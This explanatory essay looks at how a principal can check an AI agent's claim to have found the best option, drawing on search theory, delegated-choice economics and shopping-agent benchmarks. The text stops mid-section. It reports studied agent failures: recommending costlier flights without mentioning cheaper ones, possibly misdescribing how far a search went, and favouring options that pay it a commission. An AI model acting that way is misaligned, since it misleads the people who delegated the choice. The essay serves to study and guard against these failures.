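# How to check an agent's claim that it found the best option

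## What it means to call an option the best, and why the claim is hard to check

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal stated in ordinary words and pursues it through steps such as searching, comparing, filling in forms and sometimes paying. People ask agents to find flights, insurance plans and suppliers, and engineers ask them to search through possible designs. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), in *Agentic AI and consumers*, describes the change as a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes". Unlike a search engine, which returns a list for the user to choose from, an agent also makes the choice, and it often reports that its pick is the best option available. The user is poorly placed to judge that report because they delegated the task to avoid doing the search themselves.

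### The terms, and an example

The terms *principal* and *agent* come from the economics of delegation. The agent searches and chooses on behalf of the principal, who is a person or organisation. Economists had human agents in mind, such as a company division that proposes projects to its management, but AI systems now fill the same role.

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a principal who can verify the project that the agent picked but doesn't know which other projects were available. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) describes an agent that considers *n* candidates, each worth some amount *x* to the principal and possibly a different amount *y* to the agent, and proposes one. The principal never sees the other *n* − 1. Both models assume that the agent has interests of its own, but the principal would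 still see only one option if the agent had no interests and merely searched carelessly.

A few more terms make the agent's statement exact. The *option set*, S, contains every option that would count as an answer to the request, whether or not the agent saw it. The *objective*, u, is the rule by which one option counts as better than another for the principal, so that u(s) measures how good option s is. *Coverage* is the share of S that the agent examined. The *optimality claim* is the statement that nothing in the set beats the proposed option a:

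u(s) ≤ u(a) for every s in S.

The claim can be true even if other options tie with a, but a single *better option*, one with u(s) > u(a), makes it false. Because S contains every qualifying option, the claim is stronger than "the best of those I looked at". Kleinberg and Kleinberg measure delegation against a weaker standard, which is what the principal could expect from examining *n* candidates personally. An agent can meet that standard and still be wrong to claim that it found the best option.

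Suppose a small firm asks an agent to book a venue for a two-day meeting, and 400 venues qualify. If a person needs ten minutes to price and judge each one, checking them all would take about 67 hours, or more than eight full working days. The agent returns one venue and calls it the best. If it examined 40 venues, its coverage was 10%, and its claim also applies to 360 venues it knows almost nothing about.

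### One venue can refute the claim, but none can confirm it

Logicians call a statement about every member of a class universal, and the philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry in how evidence bears on such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that experience cannot verify a universal statement, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. If a firm looks up one more venue and finds it worse than the proposed one, it has learned almost nothing about the other 398. If the venue is better, the firm can stop checking, because the claim that the proposed venue is the best is false.

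Popper was writing about laws of nature, which differ from claims about a list of venues. Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*, illustrates the difference with thrown stones. "All thrown stones follow parabolas" applies beyond any list of throws, which makes it what Popper called strictly universal. "All the throws measured so far were parabolas" only sums up a finite set of cases, which Popper called numerically universal. "None of these 400 venues beats this one" is also numerically universal, so someone could in principle confirm it by checking the whole list, but that would take 67 hours.

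Even a finite list of options can be too long to check one by one. A round trip through 30 towns can run in about 4 × 10³⁰ different orders, so showing that one of them is the best requires an argument that rules out a great many orders at once.

Popper distinguished the logic of falsification from its practice, where an apparent counterexample may result from measurement error or an observer's bias. Similarly, a venue that looks cheaper may leave out catering or be available on only one of the two days. Checking that takes only ten minutes, but finding the venue may take much longer. If exactly one of the other 399 venues is better, someone who checks them in random order will need to check 200 on average to find it, which takes about 33 hours.

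Comparisons that the agent supplies deserve less weight than they tend to get. If an agent compares its chosen venue with three worse ones, it has shown only that its choice beats those three. Popper held that supporting evidence is easy to find for almost any theory, and that it counts only when it comes from a test the theory might have failed. A comparison with three venues the agent picked is a weak test, because the agent could have picked venues it already knew were worse.

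### Four ways the claim can be false

The agent left 360 venues unexamined, and one of them may be better than the one it chose. This could be true even if the agent judged every venue it saw correctly. Agents often settle on an option early.

The agent may also have **seen the better venue and misjudged it**. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, synthetic choices among four options and stated the user's priorities as numerical weights. The models were shown every option, so they could not have missed the best one by failing to find it. Over 1,440 tasks each, Mini delivered the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%, where random picking would give about 25%. The average loss was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mini fell short of the best by 0.019 and Nano by 0.057. These were small models working without tools, so the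 rates are a poor guide to what the strongest agents would do, but the models also had only four options to compare.

An agent can see every option in a catalogue and still not know which ones qualify. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, each of 192 situations offers six options, and the cheapest always fails one of the user's requirements. In 46% of the test situations, the deciding attribute appears only on a details page, so an agent that reads just the results list would miss it. "Examined", in the definition of coverage, therefore has to mean that the agent gathered enough information about an option to rank it.

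An agent can examine every option and rank them without error, but still **use the wrong objective**. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a fixed list of 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and let them look up a fictional user's profile or emails. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. When models recommended a flight that wasn't the cheapest, they usually gave no hint that a cheaper one existed. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the model interprets "cheapest" as cheap for that person.

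That $208 gap is an extreme case. Under the same instruction, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the study used only invented users and single-turn conversations. Because the users had asked for the cheapest option, we can't justify the gap by arguing that richer people like more comfortable seats.

Finally, **the agent's report may be untrue**. The agent may misdescribe the venue, for instance by quoting a price without tax, so that the actual venue differs from the one that won the comparison. It may also misdescribe its search, for instance by claiming to have compared 400 venues when it opened 40. A false account of the search doesn't by itself make the venue a bad one, since the agent may have been lucky, but it leaves a principal who cannot see the other options with no reason to believe the claim.

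### What the firm would notice without help

The firm can catch failures that show in the venue the agent proposes. A phone call to check the price and dates will expose a false description. A wrong objective is visible when the result is plainly not what the firm asked for, such as a ballroom for a meeting of eight. Often, though, it isn't visible. A $336 fare, for example, looks normal to a traveller who has never heard of the $91 one. The firm also can't tell from the proposed venue whether the agent missed another venue, misjudged one or made up its search.

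*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) uses the term "outcome verifiability" for how far a chosen item's quality can be judged by objective, machine-checkable criteria, such as price and specifications, rather than by taste or enjoyment. An agent can verify a battery's voltage but not that a novel will move its reader. A venue falls between the two. The firm can confirm the number of seats in advance, but it will find out only on the day whether people are comfortable in the room for eight hours. Outcome verifiability also covers only the chosen item, so even if the firm could check everything about its venue, it might still not know how the venue ranks against the alternatives.

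An experiment in bargaining provides some direct evidence on whether people notice a worse result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the AI company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

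Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. Two of them used only Claude Opus 4.5, which was then the company's frontier model. The other two were mixed, and a participant's agent was equally likely to run on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model Anthropic offered. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the actual goods for its 186 deals, which totaled just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed.

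The choice of model affected prices. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Based on the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. The same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and $38 with Haiku. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

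Very little of this showed up in the survey. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction with individual deals about 0.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When asked to rank what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

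These people saw the results of all four markets side by side, which an ordinary principal doesn't. The firm with its one venue has nothing to compare it with. But the participant whose agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned could see the problem without a comparison, because the fault was in the item itself.

The data support little more than Anthropic's reading that people with the weaker model "didn't seem to notice" their disadvantage. A split of 17 to 11 is compatible with chance (p = 0.345), but also with a moderate ability to tell which result was better. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to agree for the usual test to rule out chance. Fairness ratings can average 4 even when individual deals are unfair, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. The bundles also differed in contents as well as prices, so a participant could sensibly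 prefer the Haiku bundle for a book it contained.

The experiment also has the usual limits of a pilot. The participants were volunteers who all worked for the company that makes both models, and 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The experiment was also much more about negotiation than search. The Haiku users mostly lost money on terms, and nobody measured which listings their agents had overlooked. The results support the fairly modest claim that people can lose two or three dollars on a twenty-dollar purchase without noticing. We can only guess whether a firm would be as likely to miss overpaying by several hundred dollars for the venue, though it is hard to see how it would find out without a second quote.

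### Why the firm can't just inspect everything

Looking at the options directly is not a general solution for a firm that doesn't trust itself to notice, as Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Digital Search*. Users of a search engine open links, compare sources and correct mistakes, so their own choosing acts as a check on the system. Once they delegate, "the choice set from search becomes hidden". They may still be able to open the list, but Rothschild and colleagues expect that they typically won't. Having to do so for each decision would remove the efficiency gain from delegating. For search engines, measurement was a way to score performance afterwards, but Rothschild and colleagues argue that delegation to agents cannot work at scale unless someone can observe and audit whether the agent serves its user.

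This position paper presents no experiment of its own, and it slightly overrates the old arrangement. Search engine users never saw every option either. They saw a ranked page on which firms could pay for a place. Someone booking the venue by hand might have looked at a dozen places in two hours and then stopped. An agent may well improve on that, even when its claim to have found the best option is false.

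However, the venue example supports the paper's point about how much work inspection takes. Going through all 400 venues would take more than thirty times as long as the two-hour search the agent replaced, so nobody will do it to save a few hundred dollars on a room.

The Competition and Markets Authority also warns that sustained delegation may weaken people's ability to detect errors. It offers no measurement of this, but the effect is plausible. An office manager who has only ever approved an agent's suggestions, for example, lacks the rough sense of room prices that a predecessor gained from years of booking rooms.

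This argument applies to inspecting every decision in full, so a firm can still make smaller checks. It can look at a handful of venues, or examine one booking in twenty closely, for a small part of the work. It can also spend a few minutes before the search begins writing down what it means by "best". Without that definition, even a complete inspection would have no standard to measure the venues against.

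## Setting the terms before the agent searches

If the firm asks only for "the best venue", the agent has to decide which venues count, what makes one better than another and when to stop searching. A checkable request specifies the set of options and the sources that define it, the objective, any hard constraints, and a *tolerance* (how far below the true best an acceptable option may fall). It also gives a cut-off time and lists the evidence the agent must return.

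### What the request has to pin down

Naming the sources limits the search to a finite set of offers, whereas nobody can list everything on "the market". *WebMall* (2025), a benchmark for comparison-shopping agents, runs its tasks in four fixed online shops where the correct offers are known. It can therefore measure precision (the share of returned offers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct offers that the agent returned), though nobody can measure recall across the whole internet.

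The firm only has to write the question, not the answer key, which is the laborious part. *ShoppingComp* (2025), which pairs shopping requests that have many constraints with product lists verified by hand, took 35 experts more than 1,000 hours to produce 145 tasks and 558 scenarios.

Hard constraints are easy to leave out because the person delegating takes them for granted. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment with such an omission. A purchasing agent must choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that can deliver in time. Because the request doesn't state the deadline, the agent has to find it by asking the human, who isn't always available, or by searching packets of six documents padded with superseded revisions, drafts and the requirements of other purchases.

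The objective should reduce to one number where possible. Suppose the firm wants the cheapest venue, but would rather have the one nearer the station when two prices are within $50. This rule can leave it with no best venue. Take venues at $2,000, $2,040 and $2,080, each nearer the station than the last. The firm would prefer the $2,040 venue to the $2,000 one, and the $2,080 venue to the $2,040 one, because they are nearer. But it would prefer the $2,000 venue to the $2,080 one, because the $80 difference is over the $50 limit and price decides. Putting a dollar figure on each minute's walk avoids these circular preferences. Brokers who owe their clients a duty of best execution face much the same problem when they weigh price against speed.

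For the two-day meeting, the request might read:

> Find a room for 30 people on 14 and 15 April. Consider every venue within three miles of the central station that appears on the two booking sites named below or in the city's venue directory. The room must be free on both days, seat 30 at tables and have step-free access. Compare venues by total cost, which is hire, tax, lunch and equipment for both days, plus $10 for each minute's walk from the station. Any venue within $150 of the lowest total is acceptable. Stop at 5 p.m. on Thursday and ignore price changes after that. Send the written quote for your choice and a list of every venue you found. For each venue, give its total with a saved copy of the page, or the requirement it failed, or the words "not checked". If a requirement seems to be missing, ask before you search. Do not book anything.

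The cut-off time matters because a lower price on Friday doesn't make Thursday's claim false. The saved pages matter because the originals may have changed by then. The "not checked" entries let the firm work out coverage by counting rows, assuming the agent fills them in honestly.

Setting these terms doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. The models in Gupta's experiment had the user's priorities as exact weights and still often picked the wrong option. But once the formula is written down, anyone with the list of options can redo the arithmetic.

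### Three forms of the claim

"Best" can mean several things, some much harder to check than others. In the table, a, u and S have the same meanings as in the optimality claim, and L is a named list.

| Claim | Exact meaning | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Best in a named list | u(s) ≤ u(a) for every s in L | Recompute the ranking from the saved list, or have a second agent look for a better option in it |
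| Within a margin m of the best | u(s) ≤ u(a) + m for every s in S | A certificate, meaning evidence that nothing in S can exceed some limit |
| In the top q per cent | At most q per cent of S has u(s) > u(a) | A random sample of S |

The venue request requires a total within $150 of the lowest on a named list. The firm can sometimes confirm this without pricing every venue. If the listings, sorted by price, show no room under $1,900 for the two days, and lunch for 30 costs at least $600, then no total can be below $2,500. A venue with a total of $2,600 is therefore acceptable, whatever the other 399 would have quoted.

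A claim about rank is the easiest to test, but it can be true even when the firm overpays by a lot. Of 400 venues, 20 are in the top 5%. If the cheapest costs $2,000 and the next 19 cost $3,500 or more, an agent can propose the twentieth and truthfully say that it is in the top 5%, while the firm pays at least $1,500 too much. An option can also rank low and still be within a small margin of the best. If 100 venues are within $150 of the cheapest, the agent might propose the hundredth, and the firm would have no reason to mind. For most purchases the margin is closer to what people care about, so a firm should settle for a rank only if it can't get a margin checked.

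### When stopping early is right

An agent that stops before it has seen all 400 venues may still have done a good job. Checking each venue takes effort, and at some point the likely improvement from checking another is too small to justify that effort.

The economist Martin Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out exactly where that point lies. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward X inside. Opening a box costs c, and the searcher may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far. Leaving aside delays, each box has a *reservation value* z that solves

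E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average improvement from opening the box when the searcher already holds something worth z. Opening the box is worth its cost if the searcher holds something worth less than z, but not if it is worth more. Weitzman proved that the best policy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best reward found exceeds the z of every box still closed.

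Suppose every venue's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The average improvement over z is then (100 − z)²/200, so

z = 100 − √(200c).

When a look costs 2 points, z is 80, and when it costs 0.02 points, z is 98. If a point is worth $5, the higher cost equals ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, and the lower cost equals ten cents of computing. An employee following the rule would open about five venues on average to find one above 80, and an agent would open about 50 to find one above 98. So a firm that would have sensibly accepted an 80 from an employee can reasonably ask an agent for a 98.

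The price of a look may not stay at ten cents. *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies platforms that sell reports on suppliers to buyers and their agents. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a hypothetical market in verified product facts, where an agent keeps buying until the next fact is worth less than its price or the trouble of bothering a human. If sites start charging agents for each look, z comes back down.

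Weitzman's rule also applies to the order of a search. In his example, a firm can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Taken alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet starting with omega is slightly better, at 56.3 against 55.9, because a success ends the search and a failure leaves alpha still available. So an agent may have good reason to phone a venue with erratic prices before one that is reliably decent.

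The rule depends on several assumptions, many of which Weitzman himself called unrealistic. The searcher must know how rewards are distributed before opening any box, opening one box must reveal nothing about another, and there can be no limit on how many boxes the searcher may open. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways of learning the distribution during the search.

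Allowing the searcher to take a box unopened does more damage, because it can change both the order of search and the point at which to stop, as Doval (2017) showed in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two suppliers, each equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and reports that cost 1 each. If the first report reveals a 10, the buyer should stop. If it reveals a 5, the buyer should pay for the other report, which is worth 5/3 on average. If it reveals a 0, the buyer should take the other supplier without looking, since no report could change that choice. An agent can therefore be right to recommend something it never examined, so the firm has good reason to insist on a written quote for the chosen venue.

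Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that anyone facing a complicated choice ranks every outcome. He proposed that people set an aspiration level and look for something that meets it, which became known as *satisficing*. In his example, a house seller considers $15,000 an acceptable price and anything above it satisfactory. One reason Simon gave for accepting $16,000, even though $25,000 would be better, was that offers may come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

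Weitzman's z is also an aspiration level, but it is derived from the cost of looking and the spread of rewards. Whether it is worth deriving depends on how much the searcher knows. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude in their research survey, *Satisficing*, that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the risks are known, and can do very well when they aren't. A firm booking in an unfamiliar city mostly doesn't know the risks.

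### Vague goals and costly facts

A McGill University experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma suggests that vague instructions do the most harm when product details are expensive to inspect (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*). Wadi and Ma gave eight language models a choice of coffee products in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, where a model had to request each fact about a product separately. In some sessions they stated the goal vaguely, and in others they told the model to find the lowest price per weight. Each request was either free or carried a simulated charge of $10.

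When inspection was free, the goal's wording made little difference. The models chose the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions with the vague goal and 94% with the specific one. With the $10 charge, they chose it in only 29% of sessions with the vague goal, against 83% with the specific one. When given the vague goal and charged for inspection, the models often never asked for the package weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. The shop artificially listed dollars and cents as separate facts, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with a single price field. The tested models could still skip the weight.

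Hardly anyone should pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee, so a model that took the charge seriously was arguably right to stop, and the 29% doesn't simply show incompetence. The comparison between 29% and 83% matters more, because the charge was the same and only the goal changed. The results varied by model, and a simulated fee only roughly represents what search costs a commercial assistant. Still, an agent with any reason to economise seems likely to do so on whatever the request didn't mention, which for the firm might be tax or equipment hire.

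One missing fact can be enough to make an agent fail a task. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), an agent did retail tasks with a restricted set of lookup tools. It succeeded 67% of the time with all the required tools and 24% of the time when one was missing. It also made fewer calls when a tool was missing, 5.0 on average instead of 6.6, so anyone judging by the number of calls alone would have preferred the version that failed more often. This is a reason to write the required facts into the request rather than leave the agent to decide which ones are worth fetching.

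### Fixing an acceptance threshold in advance

So far the firm has tried to describe the best venue precisely enough to check for it. It could instead announce, before the search, that it will take any venue worth at least some value θ and nothing below that. It can then check a venue with one quote, because whether that venue is worth at least θ doesn't depend on the other 399.

The agent may propose whichever acceptable venue suits it, perhaps one that pays it a commission. Economists call this problem *delegated choice*. The principal can't search, but it can judge the value of the option it receives, which it can only accept or refuse. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that a well-chosen acceptance threshold still gives the principal, on average, at least half the value it would have got by picking the best of all the agent's candidates. This holds however badly the agent's interests conflict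 with the principal's.

Their proof uses a result about gambling called a *prophet inequality*. A gambler sees prizes one at a time, can keep only one, and can't go back to a prize after passing it up. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable fixed threshold gets at least half as much as the prophet on average, in whatever order the prizes arrive.

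If we rank the agent's candidates by its own preference, the agent will propose the first one that clears θ, because that is the acceptable option it likes most. The gambler follows the same rule. The agent's preferences only determine the order of the candidates, and the gambler's guarantee holds for any order, so it holds here too.

The arithmetic behind the half is short. Let θ be the median of the best candidate's value, so that something clears it half the time (with a small adjustment if ties are possible). Write (xᵢ − θ)⁺ for the amount by which candidate i exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't. The best candidate can't be worth more than θ plus all these excesses added together:

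E[best] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺].

The principal gets at least θ whenever something clears, which is half the time. It also gets candidate i's excess whenever i is the only candidate to clear, since the agent then has nothing else to propose. The chance that none of the others clears is at least a half, so

E[accepted] ≥ ½θ + ½ Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺],

which is at least half of E[best].

The guarantee of half covers the worst case across all distributions, and a firm that knows its own distribution can do better. With ten offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, a principal who saw them all and chose the best would get 90.9 on average. A principal who accepted whatever the agent liked would average 50 if the agent's preferences were unrelated to value, and 9.1 if the agent always liked the worst offer.

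With a threshold of 78.7, at least one of the ten offers will clear it about 91% of the time. Any accepted offer is worth at least 78.7, so the principal gets at least about 71.5 on average. That figure treats every accepted offer as worth exactly 78.7. If the agent chooses among acceptable offers for reasons unrelated to value, the average is about 81. Even if the agent always proposes the worst acceptable offer, the average is 78.

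In the remaining 9% of cases, no option meets the threshold, and the calculation gives the principal zero. A real firm would presumably search again. But it can't regularly accept options below the threshold, because an agent that expects this has no reason to respect it. Setting the threshold too high also hurts the firm. The median rule from the proof would set it at 93.3 here, and half of all searches would then end with nothing.

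Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that the principal can do better if it sees how much the agent gains from its proposal. If the agent's taste is unrelated to the principal's value, a suitable threshold secures 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of a perfect search. With the extra information, the figure approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. To use that information, the principal has to demand more from proposals that the agent likes more, so a venue that pays the agent a large commission would have to be particularly good.

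### Where the guarantee fails

The principal has to know how many candidates the agent examined. If the agent promised ten and looked at five, the chance that any candidate exceeds 78.7 falls to about 70%, and the guaranteed average falls to about 55. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing the agent's effort matters more than knowing how much the agent gains from the proposal. The firm that asked for a list marked "not checked" has some information about effort, but that information is only as reliable as the list.

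The firm also has to know how the venues' values are distributed. A bar of 78.7 is useless if no venue in town is worth more than 50, and almost as useless if most are worth over 500. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* that with a single agent, no rule set without this knowledge can guarantee any fixed share of the value a perfect search would obtain. A firm that books often can estimate the distribution from past quotes, and some of the research they survey covers how to learn it over repeated delegations. A firm booking its first meeting would do well to collect a few quotes itself before setting the bar. The proof also assumes that the candidates' values are independent, which is doubtful when a trade fair raises every hotel's price at once.

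Finally, the principal must be able to judge the proposal's value. A quote confirms a venue's price, but not whether the room is noisy. An agent that knows the principal can't check the noise may say the room is quiet whether or not it is.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where the agent may lie about the value of its proposal and the principal can pay to inspect that option or any other. In some cases, no rule guarantees the principal any fixed share of what perfect search would achieve. The paper therefore measures rules against the best that any principal could achieve under the same conditions.

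If one venue in hundreds is excellent and the rest are worthless, a firm inspecting venues without an agent may spend more on visits than the excellent one is worth. An agent could point to that venue, and a single visit would confirm the choice. But when visits are expensive, the firm may do better to book the most promising venue unseen than to insist on a visit.

When consulting the agent is free, the firm can secure at least a third of the best achievable payoff by using whichever of two simple rules has the higher expected payoff. One is to ask for a single proposal, inspect it and accept it if it clears a threshold. The other is to take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything. Let A be that highest expected value, and let B be the average value of the best option after subtracting the cost of inspecting it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no rule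 can earn more than A + B. Choosing without inspection earns A and inspecting one proposal earns at least B/2, and the larger of these is always at least a third of A + B. If every option costs the same to inspect, the firm can secure half of the best achievable payoff.

These figures are for the worst case, in which an agent knows every option's value and uses that knowledge against the principal. Most software that books meeting rooms is probably less strategic, but the advice also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. If a meeting costs $2,600, it is worth spending an hour visiting the proposed room in case the description is wrong. For a $20 purchase, the firm should pick something with a good reputation and skip the visit.

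## How far agents search before they choose

After the firm sends its request, the agent decides which venues to look at and when to stop. The firm sees little of this search. Researchers can study it by building the market themselves, so that they know every option, including the ones the agent ignored.

### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 agents buy for customers and 300 agents sell for businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and contractors in another. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. The customer's agent searches a directory of names and descriptions, then messages businesses to ask about prices and extras. The businesses reply with proposals, and the agent pays for the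 one it prefers.

The agents were instructed to meet every requirement at the lowest price. A customer who gets everything gains twice the average price of the items, minus what the agent paid. A customer who gets the meal but not the parking gains nothing and still loses what the agent paid. Bansal and colleagues call the sum of these gains and losses consumer welfare.

The first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least affected. When choosing contractors, it took the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% compared with 13.3%).

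Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage of speed over quality, but the ratio alone can't show that. In a companion test on the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals here were just as alike, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The rates do show that the agents mostly didn't wait to compare offers, which can lead to a worse choice when the offers differ.

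In the companion test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among businesses listed first, second and third. This suggests that the problem comes from how the options arrive. A list shows them together, but proposals come one at a time, so the agent can act on the first before it sees the second. Weitzman's rule allows a searcher to stop early when the likely gain from another look doesn't justify the effort, but waiting for a second message takes almost no effort.

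The risk for the firm is that an agent writes to a dozen venues on Monday and chooses whichever replies first. Software might prevent this by holding all the quotes until Thursday's deadline and then showing them to the model together, though that is a guess based on the list result.

The tests also covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and three small open models. All of the models tested are now more than a year old, and it is unclear how strongly current ones favour the first offer. Training can probably weaken the habit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent facing three buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and ignored the other two, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. After training that rewarded better deals, the agent quoted its list price of $34.99 to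 all three before settling on one. These are individual transcripts, so they show that the change is possible but not how common it is.

### More search results, worse purchases

Giving an agent more search results can leave the consumer worse off, even though the agent can read a hundred listings in seconds. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o (the smallest decline of any model), 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than its result suggests.

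Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the preference for early proposals partly explains these results. If an agent starts with three close matches, the first business to answer is likely to be suitable. If it starts with a hundred businesses and most lack the parking, the first to answer will often be unsuitable. Long exchanges with unsuitable businesses also add to the text the model has to keep track of. Bansal and colleagues add that their own design choices may have contributed.

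When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. These agents could handle the final comparison but were much worse at narrowing a long list. The firm can do some of that narrowing before the model compares anything. For example, a booking site's filters for date and capacity could cut 400 venues to a few dozen, although they could also remove a suitable venue that had entered its capacity wrongly.

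### Where an option sits on the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of layout with a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot with all the information it needs and is told to pick a good product for a typical person.

Allouah and colleagues generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly assigned positions and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and varied the prices, ratings and review counts. Since the positions were random, a product that sold better in the top row did so because of its position.

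They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which position, price, rating and the rest each add to or subtract from a product's score U. The probability of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

If position made no difference, each of eight identical products would sell 12.5% of the time. The second and third columns below show what the October 2025 estimates imply for identical products. The last two show how each label affects a product that would otherwise sell 10% of the time.

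| Model | Best position | Worst position | With "Overall Pick" | With "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) | 42.6% | 7.9% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by about 17%.

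Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. Replacing the screenshot with a plain text list didn't help much either, so the effect doesn't come from how models read images. A principal also can't simply learn an agent's habits and correct for them, because they can change when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

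The request in these trials was vague, so no choice was strictly wrong, and position may only have decided between products that were about equally good. Allouah and colleagues also ran tests that had a right answer. When one of several otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. GPT-4.1 also missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. But when the request named a budget, colour or brand, the newest models made almost no mistakes. Position probably matters most when the request gives the agent few criteria for choosing.

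*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a later test that includes stronger models, offered 28 models two or three New York hotels at a time and showed every set in both orders. Five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, took whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time. Kireyev counts the other 23, including GPT-5.4, as responding to the hotels themselves. That cut-off is generous, since one of the 23 still took the first hotel 80.7% of the time.

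Among those 23, Kireyev found large differences in preferences. Given the same options, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* similarly reports that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shift what agents buy in a realistic web shop. So a firm using a strong recent model should probably worry less about the order of a short list than about the model's assumptions about the firm's preferences.

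### Finding most of the answers is not finding all of them

A shop page shows every option at once, but on the open web the agent has to collect them first. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 questions, many of which have a list as the answer. The answer to one is a list of every country that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85% in World Bank data for 2023.

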